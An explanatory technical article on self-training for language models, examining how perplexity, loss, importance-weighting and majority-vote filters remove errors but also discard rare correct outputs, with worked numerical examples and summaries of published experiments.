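# When error filters also suppress legitimate novelty in self-training

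## Self-training, filters and the four kinds of output

Self-training is a family of machine-learning methods in which a model generates outputs, some procedure selects among them, and the model trains on the selected ones. Human-written examples are scarce and expensive, while a model can produce its own for the cost of computing. But a model that trains on its own mistakes learns to repeat them, so most self-training systems include a filter.

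Many of these filters reject unusual outputs because they are wrong more often than familiar ones. A *typicality filter* is any rule that rejects an output because it is unlike what a model or dataset already contains, whether or not the output is correct. Such a rule removes many errors, but it also removes correct answers of a kind that nobody has given before.

### The loop

The plainest example comes from school mathematics. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started with a pretrained language model, a large set of problems with known answers and a few worked examples. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each problem, and a program discarded every solution whose answer didn't match the known one. The researchers then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the remaining solutions and repeated the process with the new model until the scores stopped rising.

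In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran a stripped-down version on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. The model wrote ten solutions to each training problem. The researchers used the answer key to remove the wrong ones, then used 2,000 of the rest as the next training set. Accuracy on test problems rose from 41.9% to 52.5% after one round and 57.6% after four, without a larger model to learn from. A single round is often called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares it with reinforcement learning, which uses the checking program's score directly as the reward.

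An answer key covers only problems that somebody has already solved. An *exact checker* goes further by testing the output itself against a rule, as a proof checker, a test suite or the score of a finished game does. *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) used a programming-language interpreter. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote short programs and predicted what each would print. The interpreter supplied the true output, and the model trained on programs it had got wrong at least once in four tries. Over three rounds, its score on a fresh exam rose from 8.3% to 16.7%. Training once on the same amount of data reached 14.6%, so most of the gain came from the interpreter's answers and little, if any, from the repetition.

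Where no rule exists, developers often use a *judge*, a trained model that scores outputs. The judge may be a reward model, which learns its scores from preferences or ratings, or a language model with a grading prompt. It can also be the model under training. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee (2026) had models grade their own solutions, trained them on the ones that passed, and reported gains in maths, science and code. Developers can also sample many answers and use the most common one as a *pseudo-label*, an answer that training treats as correct although nobody has checked it. Real pipelines mix methods. For example, the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering by compiler output and runtime errors alongside a judge that compares pairs of responses.

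*Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a language model. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gave each successive token (a word or piece of a word). A perplexity of 20 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, and low perplexity means familiar text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists perplexity filtering among the usual stages of data curation, for discarding "incoherent or off-distribution text". Being incoherent and being off-distribution are different properties, but a perplexity threshold removes text with either one.

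### Why loops need a filter at all

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, gave the standard account of what happens without a filter. They define *model collapse* as a degenerative process in which data produced by one generation of models pollute the next generation's training set. The tails of the distribution, its rare cases, disappear first. Later, the outputs bunch together until they bear little resemblance to the original data. Finite sampling alone can cause this. Suppose a pattern occurs in one text in a thousand, and each generation trains on a thousand texts from the last. There is about a 37% chance that the sample doesn't include the pattern, and a successor that copies the sample's frequencies exactly then loses it for good. When Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on its predecessor's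 text over several generations, the outputs drifted towards sequences that the original model rated as likely, but they also developed a long tail of text that the original would never have produced. The severity depends on the set-up. When they kept a random tenth of the original data in every round, there was only minor degradation. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, counted eight definitions of model collapse in the literature and object that many prominent results assume developers delete all earlier data after each generation.

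So an unfiltered loop can lose rare cases while accumulating strange errors. Filtering out strange text may reduce the errors, but it doesn't restore the rare cases and may well remove more of them.

### Far from what?

An output is unusual only relative to some reference, and filters use different references. The reference may be the training data. For instance, *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures originality as the share of short word sequences in a text that appear nowhere in the model's training corpora. The reference may also be the current model, for which perplexity is the obvious measure, or the data a judge or detector learned from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that many detectors of unfamiliar inputs check only whether an input produces atypical internal features or unconfident predictions,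 not whether it comes from another distribution.

Whether an output counts as new can depend on whether it is compared with the training data, the model or the judge. A proof from an obscure journal might be in the training data, yet have high perplexity under the model and be entirely new to a judge trained on exam answers. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies institutions, such as hospitals and banks, that can check synthetic data only against their own records. Their filters favour samples that resemble local cases and prune valid ones that the local records don't cover, some of which a larger reference set would have kept.

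None of these distances measures correctness. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to compute the eigenvalues of five-by-five matrices and had it produce 50 candidate answers for each matrix. The candidate with the lowest perplexity was within 1% of the truth for 19.2% of matrices, while at least one of the 50 was that close for 60.4%. Always selecting the most accurate candidate would require knowing the true eigenvalues, so 60.4% is a ceiling for any selection method.

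Distance from the training data doesn't indicate quality either. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) measures novelty as distance in meaning from the pretraining corpus and acknowledges that nonsense is also distant. Padmakumar and colleagues found that raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, kept increasing originality, but past a certain point quality fell fast enough to cancel the benefit. The typicality filter therefore relies on a real pattern, since most of what a model produces far enough from the typical is bad.

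### A thousand outputs

An output can be typical or atypical, and correct or incorrect, which gives four kinds of output. Take 1,000 solutions to maths problems, of which 900 are typical and 100 are far from the reference. Suppose 80% of the typical solutions are correct, but only 10% of the others. The numbers are illustrative, but the motivation for these filters is that a small share of outputs is atypical and much less reliable than the rest.

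| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical** | *Typical-correct*: 720. The textbook method, carried out properly | *Typical-wrong*: 180. A common slip, such as averaging two speeds driven over equal distances |
| **Far from the reference** | *Novel-correct*: 10. An unfamiliar method that works | *Novel-wrong*: 90. An invented rule or a garbled derivation |

Before filtering, 730 of 1,000 outputs (73%) are correct. Dropping every atypical output leaves 900, of which 720 (80%) are correct. The filter removes 90 errors and 10 of the 730 correct solutions (1.4%), which is a good tradeoff by most standards.

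But those 10 were the only novel correct outputs. The rate of *false rejection* (discarding a correct output) is 1.4% overall, but 0% for familiar solutions and 100% for novel ones. The filter also does little to prevent *false acceptance* (keeping a wrong output), since 180 of the 270 errors are typical and it keeps them all. An exact checker would have kept all 730 correct solutions and discarded all 270 wrong ones.

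Dropping atypical outputs raises average accuracy whenever they are even slightly less reliable than typical ones. If a share *a* of outputs is atypical, and typical and atypical outputs are correct at rates *p* and *q*, the gain is *a*(*p* − *q*). Here that is 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.1), or 7 points. If half of the 100 atypical solutions were correct, the filter would discard 50 novel-correct outputs, and average accuracy would still rise from 77% to 80%. A developer who tunes a filter on average accuracy will therefore tend to see this loss reported as an improvement.

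The effect on the next round is also easy to miss. Zelikman and colleagues noticed that their loop eventually stopped solving new problems, because problems the model failed contributed nothing to training. A problem whose only correct solution is among the discarded 10 also contributes nothing, even though the model solved it. The next model starts from this narrower set, and the theory of repeated filtering concerns where many such rounds lead.

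### What averages leave out

Schaeffer and colleagues describe this statistically in terms of risk, meaning expected error. Population risk averages over all the data and tail risk only over rare cases, so tail risk can get worse while population risk holds steady. A related gap appears between two ways of scoring the same model. *Pass@k*, or coverage, is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 measures reliability on a single try and pass@20 measures the range of problems the model can solve. When Costello and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on 2,000 of its own solutions without removing the wrong ones, pass@1 rose from 41.9% to 45.1%, but pass@20 fell from 76.0% to 71.6%. Judged by pass@1 alone, the run would have looked like a modest success. When they used the answer key to filter out wrong solutions, pass@20 rose to about 83% in the first round and then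 stayed flat, while pass@1 kept climbing.

Category totals can also hide losses in image generation. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly retrained an image generator on a mixture of real and generated pictures of clothing and accessories. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, so the category looked intact by a simple count, but the most characteristic bags had fallen to 57% of their reference share. The experiment used no correctness filter, and the loss was at the centre of a rare category rather than its fringe, so it bears only on the measurement problem.

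### When the loss matters

Whether 10 solutions in 730 matter depends on what the loop is for. A typicality filter may be sensible if the aim is to match existing data, or to make a model do reliably what it already does some of the time, provided the filter's reference covers the rare cases that users need. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Bootstrapping Language Models* (harsimony, 2022), gwern explained why such training can work even though nothing new enters the system. Gwern argued that retraining on a model's own majority answers strengthens good tendencies already present and weakens bad ones, but that this "is a trick that only works once", after which the model either has the knowledge or doesn't.

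If the aim is to exceed the existing data, the ranking of the cells reverses. For a system meant to find new proofs or better algorithms, the 10 novel-correct outputs matter most, and most of the 720 are things people already had. The usual example of such novelty is Move 37 in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which human professionals would almost never have played. According to the original post, the filter's quality limits improvement, which stops once the filter scores every output equally. Gwern thought this too narrow and asked where new information comes from; in Go, the rules generate as much as anyone has the computing power to use. A typicality filter does badly on either view, because it treats everything beyond its reference alike and adds nothing the reference did not already contain. Schröder's interpreter, by contrast, adds a fact each time it runs a program the model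 had misjudged.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies a formal version of this dilemma. A learner sees examples from an unknown language, defined as a set of valid strings, and must generate valid strings it has not seen. It is consistent if, after enough examples, it produces no invalid strings, and it has breadth if it can produce all the unseen valid ones. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan had earlier shown that consistency alone is achievable for any countable list of candidate languages. Their algorithm retreats to more and more restrictive sets, and according to *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), it may end up confined to a very narrow part of the target language. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that for most collections of languages, a large class of generators, including those that work by next-token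 prediction, cannot have both consistency and breadth. Both become possible again for any countable collection if the learner also sees negative examples, which are strings labelled as invalid. A typicality filter does not supply these labels, because it discards 100 distant outputs without identifying which 90 were wrong.

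## Filtering by likelihood and training loss

The cheapest way to find unusual outputs is to reuse a number that every language model already computes, the probability it gives each token. For a text of *N* tokens, where *wᵢ* is the token in position *i*,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(*wᵢ* | all earlier tokens) )

The sum runs over the whole text. The expression inside the exponential is the average loss per token, which is the training objective, so ranking texts by perplexity gives the same order as ranking them by average loss. A classifier picks one label from a fixed list, and its loss on a single example is −log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *y* is the dataset's label for input *x*. The loss is 0.11 if the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the probability is 0.1.

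Developers usually rank all examples by one of these scores and train on the lowest *k* per cent. Some set a fixed threshold instead. The percentage method discards the same share of every batch, even one with no errors.

### Equal scores, equal treatment

Such a rule uses only an output's score. If a correct proof and a wrong one both have a perplexity of 6, every threshold either keeps both or drops both. Exact ties are rare, but the same problem occurs when correct and wrong outputs have similar scores. In the example of 1,000 solutions, 10 correct and 90 wrong ones lay far from the reference. If the correct ones are spread evenly among the wrong ones on the perplexity scale, a threshold loose enough to keep five of them also keeps about 45 errors. Changing *k* only trades false rejections for false acceptances. Separating correct outputs from wrong ones requires a second measurement that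 helps predict correctness among outputs with the same likelihood.

Averaging loss over tokens can even make a wrong solution score better than a correct one. Suppose a routine solution of 100 tokens has an average loss of 0.2, which is a perplexity of 1.22. A sign error changes one token, and the steps that follow may be as predictable as before, because the model conditions on the error. If the wrong sign has a loss of 3, the perplexity rises only to 1.26. A correct solution that uses an unfamiliar method might have an average loss of 1, which is a perplexity of 2.72. A filter with a perplexity threshold between 1.26 and 2.72 would keep the wrong solution and drop the correct one.

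### Valid words far down the list

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, measured how thoroughly good and bad continuations mix. They stopped the model Qwen3.5-35B partway through a story and ranked the possible next tokens by probability. They forced the model to continue from one candidate at a time, let it finish by always choosing its most likely token, and had a language model grade each result out of 10.

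In one case, the story so far consisted of the word "In". The top-ranked token, "2045", led to a story about the last library and scored 10. "Obsidian", at rank 201, also scored 10. A fragment at rank 208 produced the non-word "Ineeded" and scored 7. The token at rank 507 completed the word "Inebriated" and scored 10, so any rank cutoff that keeps it also keeps "Ineeded". The token at rank 508 put a Chinese word in an English sentence and scored 5. "Darth", at rank 35,007, began a good story about Darth Vader's castle.

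The researchers call this a failure of *order calibration*, meaning that the model doesn't reliably rank valid tokens above invalid ones. Their grader agreed with human annotators on about 81% of 100 texts, so some of the labels are wrong, but readers can check examples like these by eye.

The losses compound over a long text. If a cautious cutoff leaves 90% of the valid continuations reachable at each of 20 steps, only about 12% of the valid texts remain reachable at the end. Banayeeanzade and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose that keeping precision high (few invalid tokens among those kept) means losing a constant share of the valid continuations at each of *m* positions. Then under any cutoff rule that keeps whole texts valid with high probability, even one that chooses a new cutoff at every step, the share of valid texts that remain reachable shrinks exponentially in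 *m*. When the researchers fixed precision at 80%, the share of valid continuations that survived was low and didn't rise steadily with model size.

A model's likelihood ranking can be sound even when a filter based on it fails. When a model was asked to name a random US state, a rule given only the number of valid tokens, which kept that many from the top of the ranking, achieved perfect validity and diversity. The model had ranked every valid token first, and the standard rules failed only because they cut the list in the wrong place. Even the exact count wasn't enough when the task was to produce random numbers with a constraint on their sum. A likelihood cutoff can therefore work well where the valid answers form a short, familiar list, but novel-correct outputs are unlikely to be on such a list.

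These cutoffs matter for self-training because they often act before any filter scores a finished output. Standard samplers such as top-*p*, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to *p*, discard the least likely tokens at every step. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, whether or not they are valid. Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, raised the temperature of a small Qwen3 model on HumanEval+, a set of Python tasks with test suites. Pass@100 rose from 85.1% at a temperature of 0.8 to a peak of 91.0% at 2.6, then fell steeply near 3.0.

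They got further by changing the model itself. They asked it for five solutions to each problem, one at a time, showing it the earlier attempts and requesting a different one. They then fine-tuned it on all five, unfiltered, as if it had written each from scratch. Pass@100 rose to 96.0%, while pass@1 fell from 75.7% to 73.5%. The same fine-tuning on five independently sampled solutions per problem raised pass@100 by only 0.7 points. So the model could already write the unusual programs, but ordinary sampling seldom produced them.

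The unusual programs were less reliable. In a longer chain of 20 solutions, the first passed its tests 78.7% of the time and the last 61.6%. On DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, pass@1 also fell, from 35.7% to 29.3%. Fithian and colleagues trained for a single cycle on code and don't claim that the method would remain stable if repeated.

### Importance Weighting Self-Improvement

The best evidence for distance filters comes from *Importance Weighting Can Help Large Language Models Self-Improve* (Jiang, Chan and colleagues, AAAI 2025), which combines such a filter with a vote. Its starting point is that a solution can reach the right answer and still be bad training data.

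The method begins with questions without answers. Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, wrote 15 solutions to each question at a temperature of 1.1. The researchers then took a majority vote, keeping every solution that reached the most common final answer. That answer can be wrong, so some errors survive this step.

The distance filter then compares each surviving solution with a small set of human-written ones, at most 5% of the size of the training set. Its score borrows from *importance weighting*, a technique for reweighting training data so that it better represents the data a model will meet later. If the generated solutions came from the same distribution as the human ones, a weight of 1 for every solution would make the two average losses match. The further a weight is from 1, the worse the mismatch. Jiang and colleagues estimated the weight of each solution *i* as

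*w′ᵢ* = (mean loss on the human-written set) / (loss on solution *i*)

and then folded it, replacing any value below 1 with 1/*w′ᵢ*. On GSM8K, the mean loss on the human-written set was about 2.08. A generated solution with a loss of 1.04 gets a weight of 2. One with a loss of 4.16 gets 0.5, which folds to 2 as well. The researchers ranked all solutions by the folded weight, discarded the top 20% and fine-tuned the model on the rest. Unlike a plain perplexity cutoff, this filter can reject a solution for being too predictable.

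They tested the method on six datasets: two of arithmetic word problems, two of logical inference between sentences and two of common-sense questions.

| Filter | Average accuracy over six datasets |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 22.1% |
| Majority vote | 34.0% |
| Vote, then drop the most uncertain answers | 35.2% |
| Vote, then the model's own assessment | 38.7% |
| Vote, then distance from human-written solutions | 40.4% |
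| Vote, then an external reward model | 40.4% |

The distance filter beat the vote alone on every dataset and matched a reward model trained on outside data. The two arithmetic sets accounted for about 70% of the total gain, improving by 9.7 and 17.7 points, while one of the inference sets improved by less than a point. The score's ranking of examples was more useful than its exact values. When the researchers used the unfolded weights to scale each example's influence on training, instead of dropping the worst fifth, average accuracy was 34.2%, about the same as with the vote alone.

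The researchers checked what the filter removed by looking at GSM8K solutions with correct answers and the highest weights, and found most of them "notably absurd". Some were full of irrelevant or repeated material, while others left out essential steps or reached the right number by faulty logic. A vote over final answers can't detect these faults, so here the distance filter added information. But the inspection covered only the extreme cases, whereas the filter discards a fifth of the data. In three of the datasets, the researchers also compared the weights with the true answers. The share of correct answers generally fell as the weight rose, but every band of weights contained a substantial number of both right and wrong answers.

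The tests can't show how this filtering affected novelty. The human-written examples and the test questions came from the same datasets, so the filter favoured text resembling the test material. The researchers also scored one answer per question, taking the model's most likely token at each step, so the results don't measure coverage. If the discarded fifth contained an unusual method that works on problems where the standard one fails, the table would not show the loss. Detecting it would require a pass@*k* comparison on harder problems from other sources, or an exact check of the reasoning in the discarded solutions.

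The filter also uses very little information about human solutions, because the human-written set enters the formula only as its mean loss. When Jiang and colleagues tried six different subsets of the GSM8K examples, accuracy stayed between 36.5% and 37.0%. This robustness is useful, but the filter also gives a brilliant solution and a garbled one the same weight whenever their losses are equal.

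### Masking surprising tokens

Another argument for likelihood filters is that they may reduce forgetting. Fine-tuning on one task often damages performance on others, and Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, traced much of this damage to tokens to which the model assigned low probability. They noticed that models forgot less when trained on their own solutions than on human-written ones, which had much higher perplexity. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the human solutions had an average perplexity of 4.83 under Llama 3 8B Instruct, compared with 1.16 for the model's own solutions.

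To test whether perplexity was the cause, they kept the human solutions but excluded every token with a perplexity above 2.5 from the loss. A token's perplexity is one divided by its probability, so this excludes any token the model gave less than a 40% chance. The excluded tokens stay in the text as context, but the model doesn't learn to produce them.

After ordinary fine-tuning on MBPP, the Llama model's scores on other tasks fell by an average of 34.7% from their starting values. With masking, the average fall was 0.16%. Masking also improved the result on MBPP itself, from a 2.2% fall to a 3.2% gain. For competition mathematics, it changed a 17.8% fall on the target task to a 6.4% gain. Preparing the masks took a few minutes of computing, compared with nearly 17 hours to generate and check the model's own MBPP solutions.

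This strong practical result doesn't depend on removing errors. The masked tokens came from human-written reference solutions, so most of them were presumably correct. Wu and colleagues attribute the benefit to smaller changes in the model's weights. Surprising tokens change the weights more, which disturbs existing skills whether the token is right or wrong. Developers who want to adapt a model without breaking it therefore have good reason to avoid such tokens. Avoiding them is a serious drawback in a loop meant to learn new methods, because a new method differs from the model's predictions at exactly these tokens. The benchmarks here measured old skills and standard problems, so they don't show how much of a new method the model can still learn when these tokens are masked.

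### The small-loss criterion

The idea that a high loss marks a bad example is older than self-training with language models. It became popular in research on noisy labels, such as the often mistaken labels that crowd workers or web searches assign to photographs. Neural networks tend to learn the dominant patterns in such data first and memorise the exceptions later. So researchers trained a network briefly, treated the examples with small losses as correctly labelled, and continued training on those. Co-teaching, a well-known version from 2018, trains two networks, each of which selects small-loss examples for the other to train on.

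Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, worked out when it is justified to treat low-loss examples as correctly labelled. They assume that the probability *Tᵢⱼ* of an example being labelled *j* depends only on its true class *i*. A network that minimises the expected loss on such data reproduces these probabilities. Given a picture of a dog, it assigns each label a probability equal to the share of dogs with that label.

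Suppose 70% of dogs and 20% of cats are labelled "dog". Among the images with that label, a real dog has a loss of −log 0.7 = 0.36 and a mislabelled cat has a loss of −log 0.2 = 1.61, so a filter that keeps low-loss images keeps the dogs. If the labellers instead confuse the two animals more often than not, so that 40% of dogs and 60% of cats are labelled "dog", the dog's loss is 0.92 and the cat's is 0.51, and the filter keeps the cats. For the filter to favour correctly labelled examples in every class, *Tᵢᵢ* must exceed every *Tᵢⱼ* and every *Tⱼᵢ* for *j* ≠ *i*. That is, an example of any class must be more likely to receive its correct label than any particular wrong one, and every other class must receive that label at a lower rate.

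Correct labels don't have to be in the majority as long as the errors are scattered. The researchers replaced 70% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones, and 88% of the examples their version of the filter selected were correctly labelled. When the mistakes were concentrated on one wrong class and broke the condition, wrong examples sometimes had smaller losses than right ones. Self-training is more likely to produce concentrated mistakes, because a model's errors are usually systematic. If the model makes one particular mistake more often than it gets the answer right, the mistaken pseudo-labels will tend to have the smaller loss.

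The comparison holds only among examples with the same observed label, because some classes have higher losses than others throughout training. Gui and colleagues therefore ranked examples within each class, using each example's average loss over training to smooth out fluctuations.

The theory leaves out rare examples almost entirely. In the ideal network, every dog has the same loss, however odd it looks. A real network learns from finite data, and the guarantee holds only if its predicted probabilities are off by less than half the gap between the two labelling rates. With rates of 70% and 20%, the error must be less than 25 percentage points. If the training data contains few dogs of some unusual breed and the network gives one of them a 15% chance of being a dog, that dog's loss is 1.90, which is higher than the mislabelled cat's.

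### Hard or mislabelled?

Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, measured how much harm this does. In ordinary datasets nobody knows which examples are difficult and which are mislabeled, so they built datasets where they controlled both. They took Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, and made some classes harder by either including fewer images, making the images more varied, or altering them to lie closer to the boundary with another class. They also gave some classes more wrong labels, so that about 20% of all labels were wrong. Higher difficulty and more wrong labels each raised the loss and lowered the network's confidence.

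The version with fewer images most resembles the problem of novelty. Its hardest classes had a sixteenth as many images as its easiest. The table compares four filters on this version. "Accuracy over training" is the share of training passes in which the network predicted the given label. A mixture model statistically sorts examples into clusters instead of cutting at a fixed threshold.

| Filter | Wrong labels removed | Rare correct images kept | Correct labels in the remaining data | Test accuracy afterwards |
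|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss below the median | 69% | 3% | 88% | 25.8% |
| Accuracy over training, cut near the median | 88% | 0.3% | 95% | 25.3% |
| Mixture model on loss | 10% | 57% | 81% | 31.1% |
| Mixture model on accuracy over training and centroid distance | 46% | 61% | 83% | 34.9% |

Discarding half the data at random would have kept about half of the rare correct images, but the median loss cutoff kept only 3% of them. The filter that produced the cleanest data in the table, with 95% of labels correct, led to the lowest test accuracy. Part of the reason is that the median filters left about 15,500 images, while the best mixture model left 25,700. But the test set also gave every class equal weight, so losing the rare classes lowered a model's accuracy. The drop would have been much smaller on a test set with the same imbalance as the training data.

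The last row is Forouzesh and Thiran's proposed method, which adds a second measurement, *static centroid distance*. When the network first gets half of its training labels right, they measure how far its internal representation of each image lies from the average for all images with the same label. This distance rose with the amount of label noise but not with difficulty. Their explanation is that hard images move towards the rest of their class as the network learns, while wrongly labelled images needn't, because they look unlike their supposed class. Combining the distance with accuracy over training lets the mixture model separate easy, hard and mislabelled images.

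In exchange for this improvement, the method leaves more than half of the wrong labels in place. On the other two kinds of difficulty, a simpler filter based on total loss over training gave slightly better final models, by 0.2 and 0.9 points. The new measurement also captures distance from what is typical, but within a class and in the network's own representation. It can help retain a rare image that resembles its class once the network has learned what to look for. There is less reason to expect it to help with a correct example that resembles nothing else with its label.

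### When an example is learned

Another measurement is how long a network takes to learn an example. *Late Stopping* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2023) records the first point at which a network has predicted an example's given label for several training passes in a row. Networks usually learn difficult but correctly labelled examples late, and wrong labels later still. The method therefore trains for much longer than usual, discards the small share of examples the network still hasn't learned, and starts again with a new network on the rest. With fewer wrong labels in the data, the new network has a better chance of learning the difficult examples before it begins to memorise errors.

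The advantage of learning time over loss depends on the kind of error. Yuan and colleagues took 45,000 training images with 40% wrong labels and examined the 5,000 that each criterion ranked most suspect. With random errors in CIFAR-100, 84.7% of the images with the highest losses were mislabelled, compared with 98.9% of those learned last. With errors that depended on the content of each image, as human mistakes do, the figure for learning time was still 91.8%, but the figure for loss fell to 42.6%, barely better than the 40% expected from choosing at random.

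The final models' test accuracy on this last dataset differed accordingly. It was 43.7% without any filter, 45.7% with Co-teaching's small-loss selection and 59.3% with Late Stopping.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't completely distinguish rare patterns from mistakes, partly because it removes examples in large steps to save computing time. When they used it to cut the share of wrong labels from 40% to 20%, it also removed 0.3% of the correct examples in CIFAR-10 with random errors, and 8.0% in CIFAR-100 with content-dependent errors. The method also keeps some wrong labels that were easier to learn than the correct ones, such as "deer" on a picture that happens to resemble the typical deer photograph.

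Either method would need some adapting for self-training with language models. Late Stopping relies on an example's history over many passes through the data, but fine-tuning on generated text often involves far fewer. In Fithian and colleagues' main experiments, the best checkpoint by held-out loss came after one or two passes. The rare images in Forouzesh and Thiran's experiment also had others of their class, so the network could learn what they had in common. A model that finds a new proof, however, may have produced only one example of it.

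## Filtering by majority vote

A majority vote compares many outputs for the same question and keeps those that agree with the most common answer, whereas loss and perplexity score one output at a time. Developers have long used such votes to get better answers from a trained model, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another while correct solutions reach the same result. In self-training, the vote acts as a typicality filter because it measures only how common a final answer is among the current model's outputs.

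### Test-time reinforcement learning

The best-known method of this kind is test-time reinforcement learning, described in *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It trains a model on test questions without showing it the answers. For each question, the model writes 64 solutions. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the pseudo-label. Solutions that match it get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. An update based on 32 of the solutions then makes the rewarded ones more likely and the rest less likely. The cycle repeats with the updated model.

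Training on majority-vote answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mostly easier ones. On MATH-500, its progress closely matched that of the same model trained on the true answers. On AMC, another competition set, a smaller model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than its majority-vote accuracy before training. That gain is larger than expected from what gwern called a "trick that only works once." The votes improve during training, partly because practice on one problem can help with others.

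Training can also succeed when most pseudo-labels are wrong. Early in the AIME run, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards matched those the true answers would have given. Zuo and colleagues call a correct reward from a wrong pseudo-label a "lucky hit". For example, if the pseudo-label is 12, the true answer is 7 and the model answers 9, the reward is 0, as it should be. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them differed from the wrong pseudo-label too.

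But the 92% is a poor measure of how the filter treats correct answers. When the pseudo-label is wrong, every correct solution to that question gets a reward of 0, which is a false rejection rate of 100%. If the model rarely solves the question, these rejections barely lower the overall accuracy of the rewards.

### More votes for the wrong answer

Suppose 30% of a model's solutions to a problem are correct, 40% give one particular wrong answer, and the rest are spread over many other wrong answers. Each sample changes the correct answer's lead over that wrong answer by +1, −1 or 0. After 64 samples, the lead averages −6.4 with a standard deviation of about 6.6, so the correct answer wins the vote only if its lead is roughly one standard deviation above average. After 1,024 samples, the average is −102.4 and the standard deviation is 26.6, so the lead must be nearly four standard deviations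 above average.

| Share of samples | Correct answer wins with 1 vote | 64 votes | 1,024 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% correct, 40% on one wrong answer | 30% | about 15% | about 0.005% |
| 40% correct, 30% on one wrong answer | 40% | about 81% | over 99.99% |

In the second row, voting raises accuracy from 40% to 81%, which is the argument for using it. The same mechanism lowers accuracy in the first row.

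Training then makes the difference larger. In a standard formulation of reinforcement learning, if *p* is the probability of the winning answer, the ideal update changes it to

*p′* = *p* × e^(1/β) / (*p* × e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

where β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its previous version. This multiplies the odds of the winning answer by e^(1/β). Suppose that factor is 2 and the wrong answer wins every round. Its share rises from 40% to 57%, 73% and 84% in three rounds, while the correct answer's share falls from 30% to 21%, 14% and 8%. After ten rounds, the correct answer appears in about 0.07% of samples. The chance of finding it at least once in 64 tries, which was almost certain at the start, is now below 5%.

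*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) proves that this process converges on the initial majority answer, whether or not it is correct. The proof assumes that the same answer wins every vote and that each update raises its probability. Real updates move only part of the way towards the ideal. With 64 votes, the correct answer in the example would also still win occasionally at first.

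The theorem implies that majority voting suppresses unusual answers more than unusual methods. Solutions that reach the winning answer keep their relative probabilities from the original model, so an unusual proof survives if it reaches that answer. In practice, voting probably removes some variety of method too. In He and colleagues' experiments, voting made the model's token choices predictable faster than training on true answers did, although training on true answers can also lose rare solutions.

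Those experiments used a small Qwen3 model and about 17,000 maths problems. At first, training on majority-vote answers matched or beat training on true answers. Later, agreement among the samples kept rising while accuracy fell. Accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data, with the most stable settings the researchers found. Small datasets were safer, which may help explain the steady gains in the original TTRL runs on 30 to 500 questions.

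The theorem also treats each problem separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them. He and colleagues trained a model on single problems, this time rewarding its confidence instead of its agreement with a vote. In 22 of 25 cases, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong. But training on any one of six problems still corrected the model's answers to two others, even though the most confident solution to each of the six was usually wrong. So a wrong pseudo-label can hurt the model on one problem and help it on others, for example by teaching it to commit to the most likely line of reasoning, which helps wherever that line is correct.

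### Gains and losses by problem

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems from AIME 2025 and MATH-500 as three models trained. They compared the share of correct samples at the first three checkpoints with the share at the last five. Overall, the models reliably solved 44.5% of the problems both early and late in training. The models learned to solve 0.7% and got substantially worse at 21.6%, about 31 times as many. The remaining third were mostly problems the models never solved or solved only some of the time.

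The damage varied greatly between models. These are the results for MATH-500:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Problems degraded | Problems learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.9% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.2% | 81.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9% | 89.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

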